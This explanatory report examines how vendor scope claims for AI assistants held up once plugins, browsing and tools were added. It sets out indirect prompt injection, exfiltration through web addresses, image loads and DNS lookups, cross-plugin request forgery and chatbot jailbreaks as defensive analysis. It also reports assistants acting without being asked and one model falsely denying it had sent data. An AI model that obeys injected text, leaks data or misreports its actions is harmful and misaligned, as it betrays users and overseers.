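# Product scope claims for AI assistants and what happened to them when tools and plugins arrived

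## What is a scope claim, and what does a tool change?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a software product that answers requests in ordinary language. It contains a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. A scope claim is a statement, published by the company that sells an assistant, about what the assistant will or will not do, read, send or change. For example, a company may say that its assistant only reads, that it sees only files its user could already open, or that it asks before sending an email. Customers rely on such claims when they decide whether to give an assistant access to a contract or a mailbox.

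When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its limits came mostly from the fact that it could only write text for people to read. The following March, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that ChatGPT would begin to use outside services, and other vendors took similar steps. Assistants now browse the web, search company files and carry out tasks across several programs. Each addition tested whether existing descriptions of the product still held, and security researchers have published many of the results.

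### From chatbot to agent

The text a person types into a chat window is only part of the model's input. It follows a system prompt, a set of written instructions from the vendor about the assistant's role, tone and limits, which the user usually never sees. The input also includes earlier messages and any documents the user uploads. The model's reply appears in the window, and with a plain chatbot, nothing further happens unless a person acts on it.

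OpenAI's plugin announcement said that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text". That text may contain useful instructions, but another process, such as a tool, has to follow them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the steps. The developer gives the model a list of available operations and the form each request must take. When an operation would help, the model writes a structured request for it, known as a tool call. Ordinary software then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Because the model doesn't run anything itself, Anthropic explains, it can describe sending an email but needs a tool to send one.

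The software that carries out a tool call may run on the customer's machines or on the vendor's. Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, and one request from a customer's program can set off several searches before any answer comes back. A customer may therefore see a tool call only after it has run.

Browsing means using a tool that fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input. A plugin is a third-party package that gives an assistant new tools; the first ones for ChatGPT came from companies such as Expedia, Instacart and Slack. Vendors have since offered much the same thing under the names connectors, apps, actions and skills. Many of these now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking assistants to outside tools and data. In OpenAI's original design, the user chose which plugins to switch on, and the model's input then included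 those plugins' documentation, which outside companies had written.

"Agent" is harder to define. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalled collecting 211 definitions from people on Twitter before he settled on a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He complained that OpenAI alone had used the word for independent workers, a browser feature and a programming kit. This report uses it in a sense similar to his, to mean an assistant that carries out a task through a series of tool calls with little or no approval between them. The loop matters for scope claims because the result of each call feeds into the next. A sentence on a web page fetched early in a task can affect what the agent does several steps later, when the user has stopped watching.

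### Five kinds of claim

Suppose a company sells a product that "only summarises your documents". The phrase is typical, and a buyer could reasonably read five limits into it.

| Kind of claim | What it limits | What the buyer takes the phrase to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | What the assistant talks about | It writes about the documents and nothing else |
| Capability | What it can do | It produces summaries and cannot send, buy or delete |
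| Data | What it can read | It reads the files the user hands over |
| Destination | Where data can go | The contents come back to the user and go nowhere else |
| Permission | When it may act | It does something only when the user asks |

Real vendors tend to write narrower claims than this. The 2023 plugin announcement made a capability claim that the browsing tool was limited to GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page, and so could not submit forms. It also made a destination claim that code ChatGPT wrote and ran would have no internet access, and a permission claim that plugins would act in response to a user's "explicit request".

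Microsoft makes a data claim about its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot: "Data access is always scoped to the signed‑in user's permissions." The same documentation also makes a destination claim, that customer data stays within the Microsoft 365 service boundary. These claims limit different things, since an assistant could open only the files its user may open and still send their contents to a stranger.

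Some claims are worded too loosely to be shown false. OpenAI writes in *Understanding prompt injections*, a guide for ordinary users, that it "often" designs agents to ask for confirmation before important actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. Such a request is an approval prompt. Because of the word "often", an email sent without one would not contradict the claim, though it might well surprise someone who had read the guide.

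### One hostile document, three versions of the product

The summariser becomes vulnerable to prompt injection when somebody other than the user writes part of what the model reads. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker needs no access to the assistant. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) gave an early account of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant and code-completion tools. They wrote that, until then, the person prompting the model had been assumed to be its user. They explained that the attack works because these products blur the line between data and instructions, since the model receives both as text.

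The simplest version of the summariser has no tools. A purchasing manager uploads a supplier's proposal that contains instructions in type too faint for a person to notice. The summary might include an irrelevant paragraph urging the manager to ring a certain number, which would break the topic claim. A cleverer supplier would instruct the summariser to leave out the cancellation fee. That summary would still be about the document, and the product would have sent nothing, opened nothing and acted only when asked. All five claims would hold even though the manager was misled, because none of them was about accuracy.

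In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting version of this, in which a candidate hides text in a CV so that the model approves it for interview. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses nearly the same case to distinguish the trusted prompt supplied by the employer's system from the untrusted data supplied by the candidate. The harm in these cases is real, but it requires somebody to believe the output and act on it, and that person could also open the CV.

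Now the vendor lets the summariser open web addresses so it can read pages the documents link to, but leaves the advertising unchanged. The capability claim becomes false that day, even without an attacker, because the product now does something besides summarising. An attacker gains an outbound channel, meaning any way for data to leave the system. Requesting a web page provides one because the request sends the whole address to the site's owner, including any data written into it. Sites commonly keep those addresses in their logs, as OpenAI explained in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). If the supplier's hidden text induces the model to request an address containing a figure from a rival's bid in the same conversation, the supplier can read the figure in a log file. This is exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who should not have it. The manager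 may see nothing, since the request can happen in the background.

So the destination claim fails. The permission claim also fails on any natural reading, because the manager asked for a summary and the model sent a message to a stranger. Limiting the tool to GET requests would not have prevented this, because the data gets out when the tool fetches a page. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the restriction reduced some risks without eliminating them. The data claim is more accurate. The model now reads web pages that the manager never supplied, but the only private material it can reach is still what the manager put into the conversation.

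Whether a product is "text only" depends on what the surrounding software does with the text. Even without tools, ChatGPT may have had a way to send data out. For much of 2023, its window loaded images from any address the model wrote, and loading an image sends a web request to that address. OpenAI added a check that December. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Willison (2023) welcomed the check as overdue but found its design a little odd.

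In the last version, the vendor adds a plugin that reads the user's email so people don't have to upload attachments. The hostile proposal can now cause a search of the mailbox, followed by a web request that sends out the results. The data claim is then no longer true either, at least as the buyer understood it, because nobody handed over those messages to be summarised. The attack is also easier, because anyone can send the user an email, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for an upload.

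Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) names the three ingredients that make this possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating outward. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a related scheme in which an attacker needs a "source" (a way to influence the system) and a "sink" (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). The summariser's documents were always a source. The web tool added a sink, and the mailbox added private data worth stealing.

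OWASP, an open software security community, describes a similar product in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. A personal assistant needs to read mail to summarise it, but the plugin its developer chose can also send mail, and a malicious message gets the assistant to forward sensitive information. OWASP suggests a plugin that can only read, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send". Any of the three would stop that leak. None would be enough for the invented summariser while it still had the web tool, because the assistant could put the mail's contents in a web address it requests. A vendor who checks each tool separately can miss this second route.

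### Whose authority was it?

A data claim like Microsoft's would have remained true throughout the third version, because the product opened the manager's own mailbox with the manager's own permissions. The failure was that it used those permissions on behalf of somebody else. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

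The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true" 1988 story by the engineer Norm Hardy about a time-sharing company. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the engineers had given it a licence to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the debugging output file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy concluded that the code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody added the licence.

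Similarly, the summariser's advertising claim, "Only summarises your documents", was a fair description of the first version, but a change elsewhere in the product made it false.

The company's engineers first patched the system so that the compiler could choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy argued for using tokens, known in computer security as capabilities, that both identify a file and authorise a program to write to it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no token for it. David C doubts that language models can have an equivalent and calls them "inherently confusable". He advises designers to choose a model's tools on the worst-case assumption that an attacker can use all of them directly.

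This is an argument for least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its current task. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for phone app developers, applies the rule to both the assistant's tools and the phone permissions behind them. David C reports a stricter version from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop to the level of whichever party's text it is processing. The summariser would then lose access to the mailbox while it was reading a supplier's proposal, so it couldn't compare the proposal with last month's emails about it, which a user might have good reason to want.

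Excessive permissions also do damage without an attacker. OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers damaging actions whatever caused the model to malfunction, and its list of triggers includes ordinary errors by a poorly performing model. The risk ranked sixth in the 2025 list and third in the list OWASP (2026) announced in September. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, said in the announcement that this was the first edition to weigh members' judgement against a large body of incident data, and that the two agreed most clearly on this risk. Zenity sells protection for agents, so Bargury is not a neutral source, but the higher ranking is consistent with the fact that a mistaken output does more harm when software acts on it.

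### When a claim has survived

A scope claim survives if its stated limit held and covered the harm a reader would assume it covered.

Whether a limit held depends on the product, the date and the tools attached. In June 2025 Willison listed 14 cases of data theft through prompt injection that researchers had reported since April 2023, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel that let the data out. A claim that is true after such a fix may have been false while customers were relying on it, and that counts as a failure. A lack of reported failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may only mean that nobody competent has tried to break the limit or that nobody has published the results.

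The condition about coverage takes more judgement because readers differ, but it is needed because a vendor can make almost any claim true by narrowing it. "The browsing tool makes only GET requests" could be true even while the tool leaks a contract. A reader who thought it meant that no data could leave would have misread the sentence, but would still be right to feel misled. OpenAI offers a reasonable benchmark for what people expect, which is that potentially dangerous actions and transmissions of potentially sensitive information should not happen "silently or without appropriate safeguards".

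A narrow claim can still meet both conditions if the vendor states its limits alongside it. OpenAI did this in a January 2026 post on the web-address problem. The company promised to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the addresses it fetches. Before an automatic fetch, software checks whether that exact address already appears in an index of public pages compiled without access to anyone's conversations. If it does not, the agent must try elsewhere or the user sees a warning. The post also lists what the guarantee leaves out, including whether a page is trustworthy and whether it contains harmful instructions. A reader who reaches that list knows which harm is covered, and a researcher knows what result would prove the claim false.

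The summariser's vendor could do the same by writing, "This product reads the file you upload, and it has no means of opening web addresses or any other file." This would be less appealing as advertising, and it would need another sentence to warn that a deceptive document can produce a deceptive summary. But it would have been true of the first version, and whoever added the web tool would have had to change it.

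## Why do written instructions fail to limit an assistant?

The summariser's reworded claim would hold because of what its software can access. Many limits on assistants rest on something weaker, an instruction in the system prompt about what to avoid. The operator, the company that deploys the assistant, might tell it to discuss only cars or only parcels. Customer-service bots were an early public test of such instructions, when most of these bots could do little except talk.

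### Bots that changed the subject

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based bot on its website. A visitor told the bot how to answer, then offered to buy a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* records the reply: "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies." Futurism noted that the offer was not binding. Other visitors got the bot to write a poem and recommend a Tesla. Fullpath, which supplied the bot, then shut it down on the dealer's site.

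Fullpath's chief executive defended the product within days. Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, counted 3,000 attempts to make the bot say silly things and reported that 99% of them failed. This is the vendor's own count, but Business Insider reviewed some of the logs and found that the bot often did refuse and insist on talking about cars, according to a report carried by the AI Incident Database. The instructions therefore had a real effect, but on Horwitz's figures they also failed about 30 times, and one screenshot was enough to get the dealer mocked. Horwitz also said that hundreds of attempts to hack the system had failed, though how much credit the instructions deserve for that depends on whether the bot had access to anything worth stealing.

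The next month Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, was trying to trace a parcel and could not get the delivery company DPD's chatbot to put him through to a person. He asked it instead for a poem about the company's failings, and it wrote one about a useless chatbot named DPD. *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that it also swore when Beauchamp asked it to, after telling him it was not allowed to swear. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched the AI off. The update may have removed some of the bot's instructions, but the rule against swearing had apparently survived in some form, since the bot mentioned it before breaking it.

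Better models have not ended this problem. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a bot on the clothing company Gap's website had answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, the startup behind the bot, said that a "bad actor" had attacked more than a dozen of its clients' bots. EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* reports Sierra's claim that its abuse-detection system caught every attempt except the one on Gap, where the guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured". If that is right, the other bots stayed on topic with help from a separate detection system, so their success is weak evidence that written instructions work alone. When The Information's reporter asked the bot of Glean, an AI search company, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20, it recommended two to three bottles.

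Screenshots of such exchanges are poor evidence unless somebody can repeat the exchange. In March 2026 developers shared examples of the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle writing code. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* treats the behaviour as real, while Chipotle told the trade publication CIO.com that the viral image was Photoshopped and that its bot does not use generative AI. CIO.com's article, *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), does not confirm the case, but CIO.com staff reproduced similar behaviour at Amazon.

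Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* describes more mixed results with Amazon's shopping assistant. The assistant explained the differences between two processor designs at the first attempt, then resisted most of what the reporter tried next. A reader reasonably objected in the comments that comparing processors is a good question for a shopping assistant. "Only shopping" has no clear boundary, so an operator who writes it leaves the model to decide what counts as shopping.

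In all these cases the harm came mostly from what the assistants said. The companies were embarrassed and sometimes paid for computing they had not meant to give away. A chatbot's words can have more serious consequences, as when a passenger won a case against Air Canada over a refund rule its chatbot had invented (University of Sydney, 2026). As with the doctored CV, though, somebody had to rely on the words before they did any harm.

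### One sequence of text

Nik Kale, a security specialist, told CIO.com that a system prompt is "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism". The way a model receives its input explains why. Suppose the dealer's system prompt says to discuss only cars, and a visitor asks for a poem. The software around the model joins the prompt and the request, along with any earlier messages and documents, into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). It inserts tags between the parts to label each as coming from the operator, the user, a tool or the model.

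The model then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. No step compares the reply with the operator's rule. The rule is only part of the text the model uses to calculate the probabilities. Training on example conversations has made a polite refusal the likely continuation when a request conflicts with the system prompt. A differently worded request shifts the probabilities, and over thousands of attempts some replies will break the rule. Fullpath's 99% figure is consistent with this.

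The tags that mark where text comes from started as a formatting convention. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how a model without them might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", because it was only continuing the text. People began typing labels for the two speakers so that the model would supply an answer. Developers later replaced these labels with tags that only their software could insert, and gradually came to rely on the tags for security. The model was supposed to give the operator's text priority over the user's, and to treat text from a tool as information, not as instructions.

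Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023, could read web pages, so a third party's text could join the sequence. Greshake and colleagues used it for an early demonstration of indirect prompt injection, in which they hid instructions in a page. When a user had that page open, Bing Chat generated replies meant to get personal details from the user. The attack still worked through words, since the user had to fall for the replies and type the details in.

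### Why a database can do better

Programmers had dealt with a similar problem before. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a careless programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box, the visitor can change what the command does by typing a fragment of SQL. Attackers have used this trick, known as SQL injection, for nearly thirty years, sometimes to copy or alter an entire database.

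Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database works out the structure of the command first, then treats whatever fills the gap as a value. If a visitor types a command into a customer search box, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name. This works for every possible input, including new kinds of attack, because it doesn't depend on detecting attacks.

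In December 2025 David C warned security staff that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He argued that a database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He agrees that developers can make attacks harder by marking the untrusted part of a prompt, but the marks are just more input to the same prediction. He has less faith in blocking known attack phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording.

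SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when websites already depended on SQL but few had protected themselves, and safer defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. He expects a similar wave of attacks if companies put language models into most of their applications without designing for this weakness.

### Text that sounds like the user

David C's argument about how language models work in general doesn't explain why a model trained to respect the tags still gets them wrong. To find out why, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five kinds of tag and recorded the models' internal activity as they processed the text. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on these recordings to estimate which kind of tag surrounds a piece of text. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the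 tags.

They then applied the probe to real conversations. In one test they put text written by users inside tool tags, which is roughly the position of a command hidden in a web page. The probe still gave an average probability of between 76% and 88%, depending on the model, that the text came from the user. It should have classed the text as tool output if the tags governed the model's internal activity. A false statement about who had written the text could also raise the probability. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. The tag and the style of the writing seem to affect the same internal signal. Operators control the tags, but style usually has the stronger effect when the two conflict, and anyone can imitate it.

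In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded more often when the readings showed the hidden command registering more strongly as user text. That is a correlation, but a separate experiment gives better evidence of cause. Text that imitated the model's own reasoning often got past its safety training, but the same argument reworded in a different style did so far less often.

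Earlier research found that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. The probe results suggest why. Text registered less strongly as the operator's the further it was from the start, and inserting extra system tags made no difference. An operator who appends a new topic limit after each embarrassing incident may therefore be putting the newest limits where they have the least effect.

The probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the explanation may fit the largest commercial models less well. But imitating a model's reasoning did work against OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model of 2025.

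### What training can promise

Models do learn to rank instructions by source. In 2024, researchers proposed a way to train this, called the "instruction hierarchy". The model is trained on examples in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, and is rewarded for following the higher one. This seems to help. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary fake command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested followed it no more than 2% of the time.

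The same command succeeded in at least 56% of attempts on every model once Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning. They conclude that the models had mostly memorised what attacks look like and had not learned to track where text comes from. They accept that developers can train against this new attack too, and that this works "to a point", but they expect each new attack to need its own fix. They also think that a model that has learned to distrust every request to upload a file will sometimes refuse when its own user makes one, so that the model, rather than the user, decides what is allowed.

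A developer who trains a model this way can honestly promise fewer failures against attacks like those tested. That may be enough for a bot that only talks about cars. But the developer cannot promise that every attack will fail, and a patient attacker can keep looking for one that works. A parameterised query supports the stronger promise because separating commands from data is part of how the database processes a command. Ye and colleagues leave open whether a different design or training method could keep sources as separate inside a model, while David C is more pessimistic.

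I think even a perfect ranking would leave a gap.

Even a model that obeyed only its operator and user would have to take facts from the pages it read, and false facts can lead to a harmful action even when the pages contain no hidden commands. The model would also have to interpret rules such as "only shopping".

### What tools changed

The Watsonville bot broke its instructions in an ordinary conversation, without tools, and attackers exploit the same weakness in agents. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that a trick that gets forbidden text out of a chatbot can become a command to read, write or send in an assistant connected to other software. If the dealer had linked its bot to a program that issues sales contracts, the one-dollar conversation might have produced a contract.

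Tools also increased the number of people who could exploit the weakness. A visitor to the dealer's site could mislead the bot only in his own chat, and he was the one who received the silly answer. Once an assistant reads web pages or email, the people who write them can try to mislead it too, and the person harmed may have typed nothing unusual.

Companies have since given their customer-service bots tools too. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) reports that a security researcher got some of these bots to send phishing emails from the companies' real addresses.

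## Did the limits stated for ChatGPT plugins hold?

In its plugin announcement of 23 March 2023, OpenAI made promises about explicit requests, GET-only browsing and code without internet access. It also described what plugins would do as "safe, constrained actions" and said that a retrieval plugin, which searched a person's or company's own documents, would have no external effects.

OpenAI did not present these limits as complete, and it warned of "significant new risks". Its red teamers, people who attack a product to find its weaknesses, had already found ways for plugins to carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, and bypass safety restrictions. OpenAI said these things could happen if it released plugins "without safeguards". So the company knew the main dangers in March, but it was not yet clear whether its safeguards would contain them.

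### Actions nobody asked for

*ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how he first noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT use a plugin. He opened a page through ChatGPT with the Expedia plugin switched on. Text on the page called for a flight search, and ChatGPT ran one although he hadn't asked for it. The search wasted only time and a little computing, but he pointed out that a page could just as well have made ChatGPT order bread and bananas if the user had a plugin for buying groceries.

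The plugin system made this possible. Users chose which plugins to switch on, and the model then called them "as needed to fulfill user intent", in OpenAI's words. OpenAI did not describe any step where other software would check that the user had asked for a flight search. If the model mistook a web page's text for the user's request, the search went ahead.

In May 2023 Rehberger showed that the same weakness could expose private data. He used two third-party plugins. WebPilot fetched web pages, and Zapier connected ChatGPT to the user's email, Google Drive, Slack and other services through OAuth, a standard way to grant access to an account without sharing its password. When ChatGPT read a hostile page through WebPilot, it fetched the user's latest email through Zapier and summarised it. It then used WebPilot to request a web address containing the summary, which sent it to the attacker.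 Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called this the first working demonstration he had seen of an attack that extracted private data through ChatGPT plugins.

Each plugin had worked normally, but ChatGPT was the confused deputy, using the victim's access to email on behalf of whoever wrote the page. Rehberger called the attack "cross plugin request forgery", after an older attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send commands without the visitor's knowledge, for instance to change a home router's firewall settings.

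A plugin called Chat with Code gave ChatGPT access to the user's account on GitHub, where programmers store and share source code. Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* that a hostile web page could use the plugin to steal private code and make all of the user's private projects public. By then OpenAI had a rule to reject plugins that acted without asking the user to confirm, but Chat with Code was in the store anyway. Rehberger concluded that nobody was enforcing the rule.

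He also downloaded the descriptions of all 445 approved plugins and found that 51, about one in nine, used OAuth, which he took as a sign that they could probably act as the user or reach personal data. He tested only a few of the 51 and did not report what share were vulnerable, so the figure shows how many plugins deserved a careful review but gives little indication of how many would have failed one. Systematic studies of the store came later.

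Rehberger wrote that he had contacted OpenAI at least four times about these problems, with little response. A public accident may have had more effect. A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue (a posted bug report or task) in the middle of a conversation. The Chat with Code plugin was switched on, and there was no sign of an attacker. The report reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A few hours later OpenAI removed the plugin because it did not ask for confirmation, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. Rehberger noted that other plugins remained vulnerable.

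The claim that plugins act on explicit requests did not hold. It might be true if read very literally, because OpenAI wrote that plugins "can" act on request and never said they would act only then, but few customers would have read it that way. The word "constrained" was more accurate, since a plugin offered ChatGPT only the operations its developer listed. For Chat with Code, though, those operations included making private code public, so being constrained did not make the plugin safe.

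### Zapier's fix and the login flaws

Zapier responded quickly by requiring authenticated confirmation, so users had to approve each request on Zapier's own website. Embrace The Red explained that a confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because an attacker could instruct ChatGPT to open it. With this external enforcement, Zapier's software would not release the email until the account holder approved, whatever text ChatGPT produced.

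The extra step made the plugin more tedious to use. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, a question on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif asked whether anyone had found a middle ground for plugins that handle email, and what OpenAI was doing about the problem. One reply pointed him to OpenAI's careers page, and another said that if there were an easy solution, it would already be in place. Developers had to decide how much protection to build, and users had no simple way of knowing what the developers had decided. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to solve the problem once, inside ChatGPT. He argued that, by default, one plugin should not be able to trigger another, and users should be able to see what data a plugin was about to receive.

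Some plugin flaws had nothing to do with misleading the model. Salt Security (2024), a company that sells protection for connections between programs, described three kinds that its research team, Salt Labs, had found in the software that handled installation and logins:

- **Installation.** An attacker could send a user an approval code for a malicious plugin, and ChatGPT would install it on that user's account. The plugin might then receive whatever the user typed.
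- **Identity checks.** PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, did not properly check who was requesting a login code. Through one plugin built with it, AskTheCode, an attacker could get into another person's GitHub account.
- **Redirection.** Several plugins did not check the web addresses used during login. An attacker who sent the victim a link could steal the login code and take over the victim's account with the plugin.

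The installation flaw was in ChatGPT itself. It undermined users' control over which plugins to switch on, the one decision that OpenAI's design had clearly left to them. Salt Labs reported its findings to OpenAI in July 2023 and to the plugin developers that September, according to SC Media. Salt Security announced the flaws in March 2024, after the companies had fixed them, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them. The flaws still count against calling the plugins "safe". They would have left accounts exposed even if the model had never obeyed instructions on a hostile page.

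### What a GET request can carry

A browser usually submits something like an order form by sending a POST request. OpenAI's browsing plugin could not send POST requests, so it was much less likely to buy something or change an account by mistake.

But a GET request can still carry data out in its address, as it did with the summariser's web tool. When somebody searches for "cheap flights", for example, the search engine usually receives those words in the address of the results page. The GET restriction therefore limited what ChatGPT could change on a website much more than what information it could give to the site's owner.

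The WebPilot case shows that a request for a page can leak data, in this case the email summary. It doesn't disprove OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI had promised the GET restriction only for its own browser, and WebPilot was a third-party plugin.

In November 2023, Avram Piltch, the editor-in-chief of Tom's Hardware, followed up one of Rehberger's reports with his own test, described in *ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole*. Without using a third-party plugin, he uploaded a file containing a made-up password to ChatGPT, then pasted in the address of a page he had built, which combined a weather forecast with hostile instructions. ChatGPT summarised the weather and also sent the password to his server inside a web address. Over several days the attack worked often but not always. In some sessions ChatGPT would not open the page, or replied that it was not allowed to send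 file data this way. In others it produced a link that leaked the data only if he clicked it.

Piltch did not establish which part of ChatGPT made the request. If the browser made it, OpenAI's claim that the browser was limited to GET requests could still have been true, even though the password leaked. If the code execution environment made it, OpenAI's claim that this environment had no internet access did not hold.

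None of these researchers reported that OpenAI's browser had submitted a form in the way the company had ruled out. The limit to GET requests probably held as stated, but it was too narrow to protect private data. OpenAI correctly warned that the restriction would not eliminate every risk, but it did not tell customers which risks remained.

### Reading without external effects

The retrieval plugin was open-source software that developers could run themselves. It searched files, notes or emails and added the best matches to the conversation. OpenAI reasoned that because the plugin did nothing else, it had no external effects, and the main risk was "data authorization and privacy". OpenAI advised developers to include only material they had the right to use and share in users' sessions.

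This was a fair description of the plugin on its own. But the matches ended up in a conversation where another tool might be available and could send them elsewhere. In Embrace The Red's post on the removal of Chat with Code, Rehberger made the general point that operations that only read are exposed too. In the older browser attack, a hostile page can make the browser send a command to another site but normally cannot see the reply, so the danger lies mostly in commands that change something. ChatGPT reads the reply, and an attacker who controls what it does next can have it pass the reply on.

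These researchers did not publish an attack on the retrieval plugin. In the nearest case, Zapier's, reading an email changed nothing in the mailbox but made the theft possible. The claim held only for a plugin considered on its own, so it was too narrow to matter to people who used plugins together, as ChatGPT allowed.

### A leak that none of the claims covered

ChatGPT could also send data out without a plugin, through images loaded in its chat window. The model could display an image by writing Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. If a hostile page got the model to put private data in the image's address, the user's browser sent that data out when it loaded the image, without the user clicking anything.

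Rehberger reported this to OpenAI on 9 April 2023, and OpenAI classed it as "won't fix", according to his Embrace The Red post *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. Another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, published a version of the attack the same month. Willison (2023) reports in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* that Samoilenko used a single-pixel image, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

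Microsoft had the same flaw in Bing Chat and fixed it in May 2023 by restricting which sites its page could load images from. OpenAI took until December, when its web app began checking with an OpenAI server that an address was safe before loading an image from it. Rehberger tested the change the morning it appeared and found that it blocked his original attack but still let small amounts of data through, roughly a character at a time. Nine of the 36 addresses he tried for this passed the check. The check ran in the web app, so the iPhone app did not have it.

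OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025. In its January 2026 post on web addresses, OpenAI explained why it chose its index of public addresses over an approved list of reputable sites. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request could start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

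In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger called the new check a significant improvement, though he thought that an attacker could still leak small amounts by choosing among addresses already in the index. OpenAI acknowledged this as well. He also worried that teams within the company might forget to use the check, since earlier versions had been missing from the Mac and iPhone apps. (OpenAI later added a stricter optional setting, Lockdown Mode.)

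None of the four claims from March 2023 was about images, so this flaw did not make any of them false. A customer who checked all four would still have missed it, because OpenAI had described limits for the individual tools but not how data might leave ChatGPT as a whole.

### Code without internet access

The claim about code had the firmest control of the four. OpenAI ran the code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with its own files, and used network controls to block connections to the internet. This block does not depend on the model recognising an attack. OpenAI admitted that it made the tool less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff".

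Keeping data inside a sandbox depends on blocking every route out, and at some point OpenAI missed one. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a sandbox that refused ordinary connections but could still look up website names through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into a numerical address. A lookup may pass through several servers before it reaches one run by the name's owner, who also receives any data written into the name.

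Check Point's researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms. The researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment, and the user saw no warning or request for approval. When asked directly whether it had sent the data anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. According to Check Point, the model operated as if the sandbox could not send anything out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer. The researchers could also use the channel in reverse to run commands inside the sandbox.

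OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point did not report how long the channel had been open, so its work does not show whether the claim was true in 2023. The sandbox blocked ordinary connections, but with that channel open it did not meet OpenAI's own standard, which was to "prevent external internet access from executed code".

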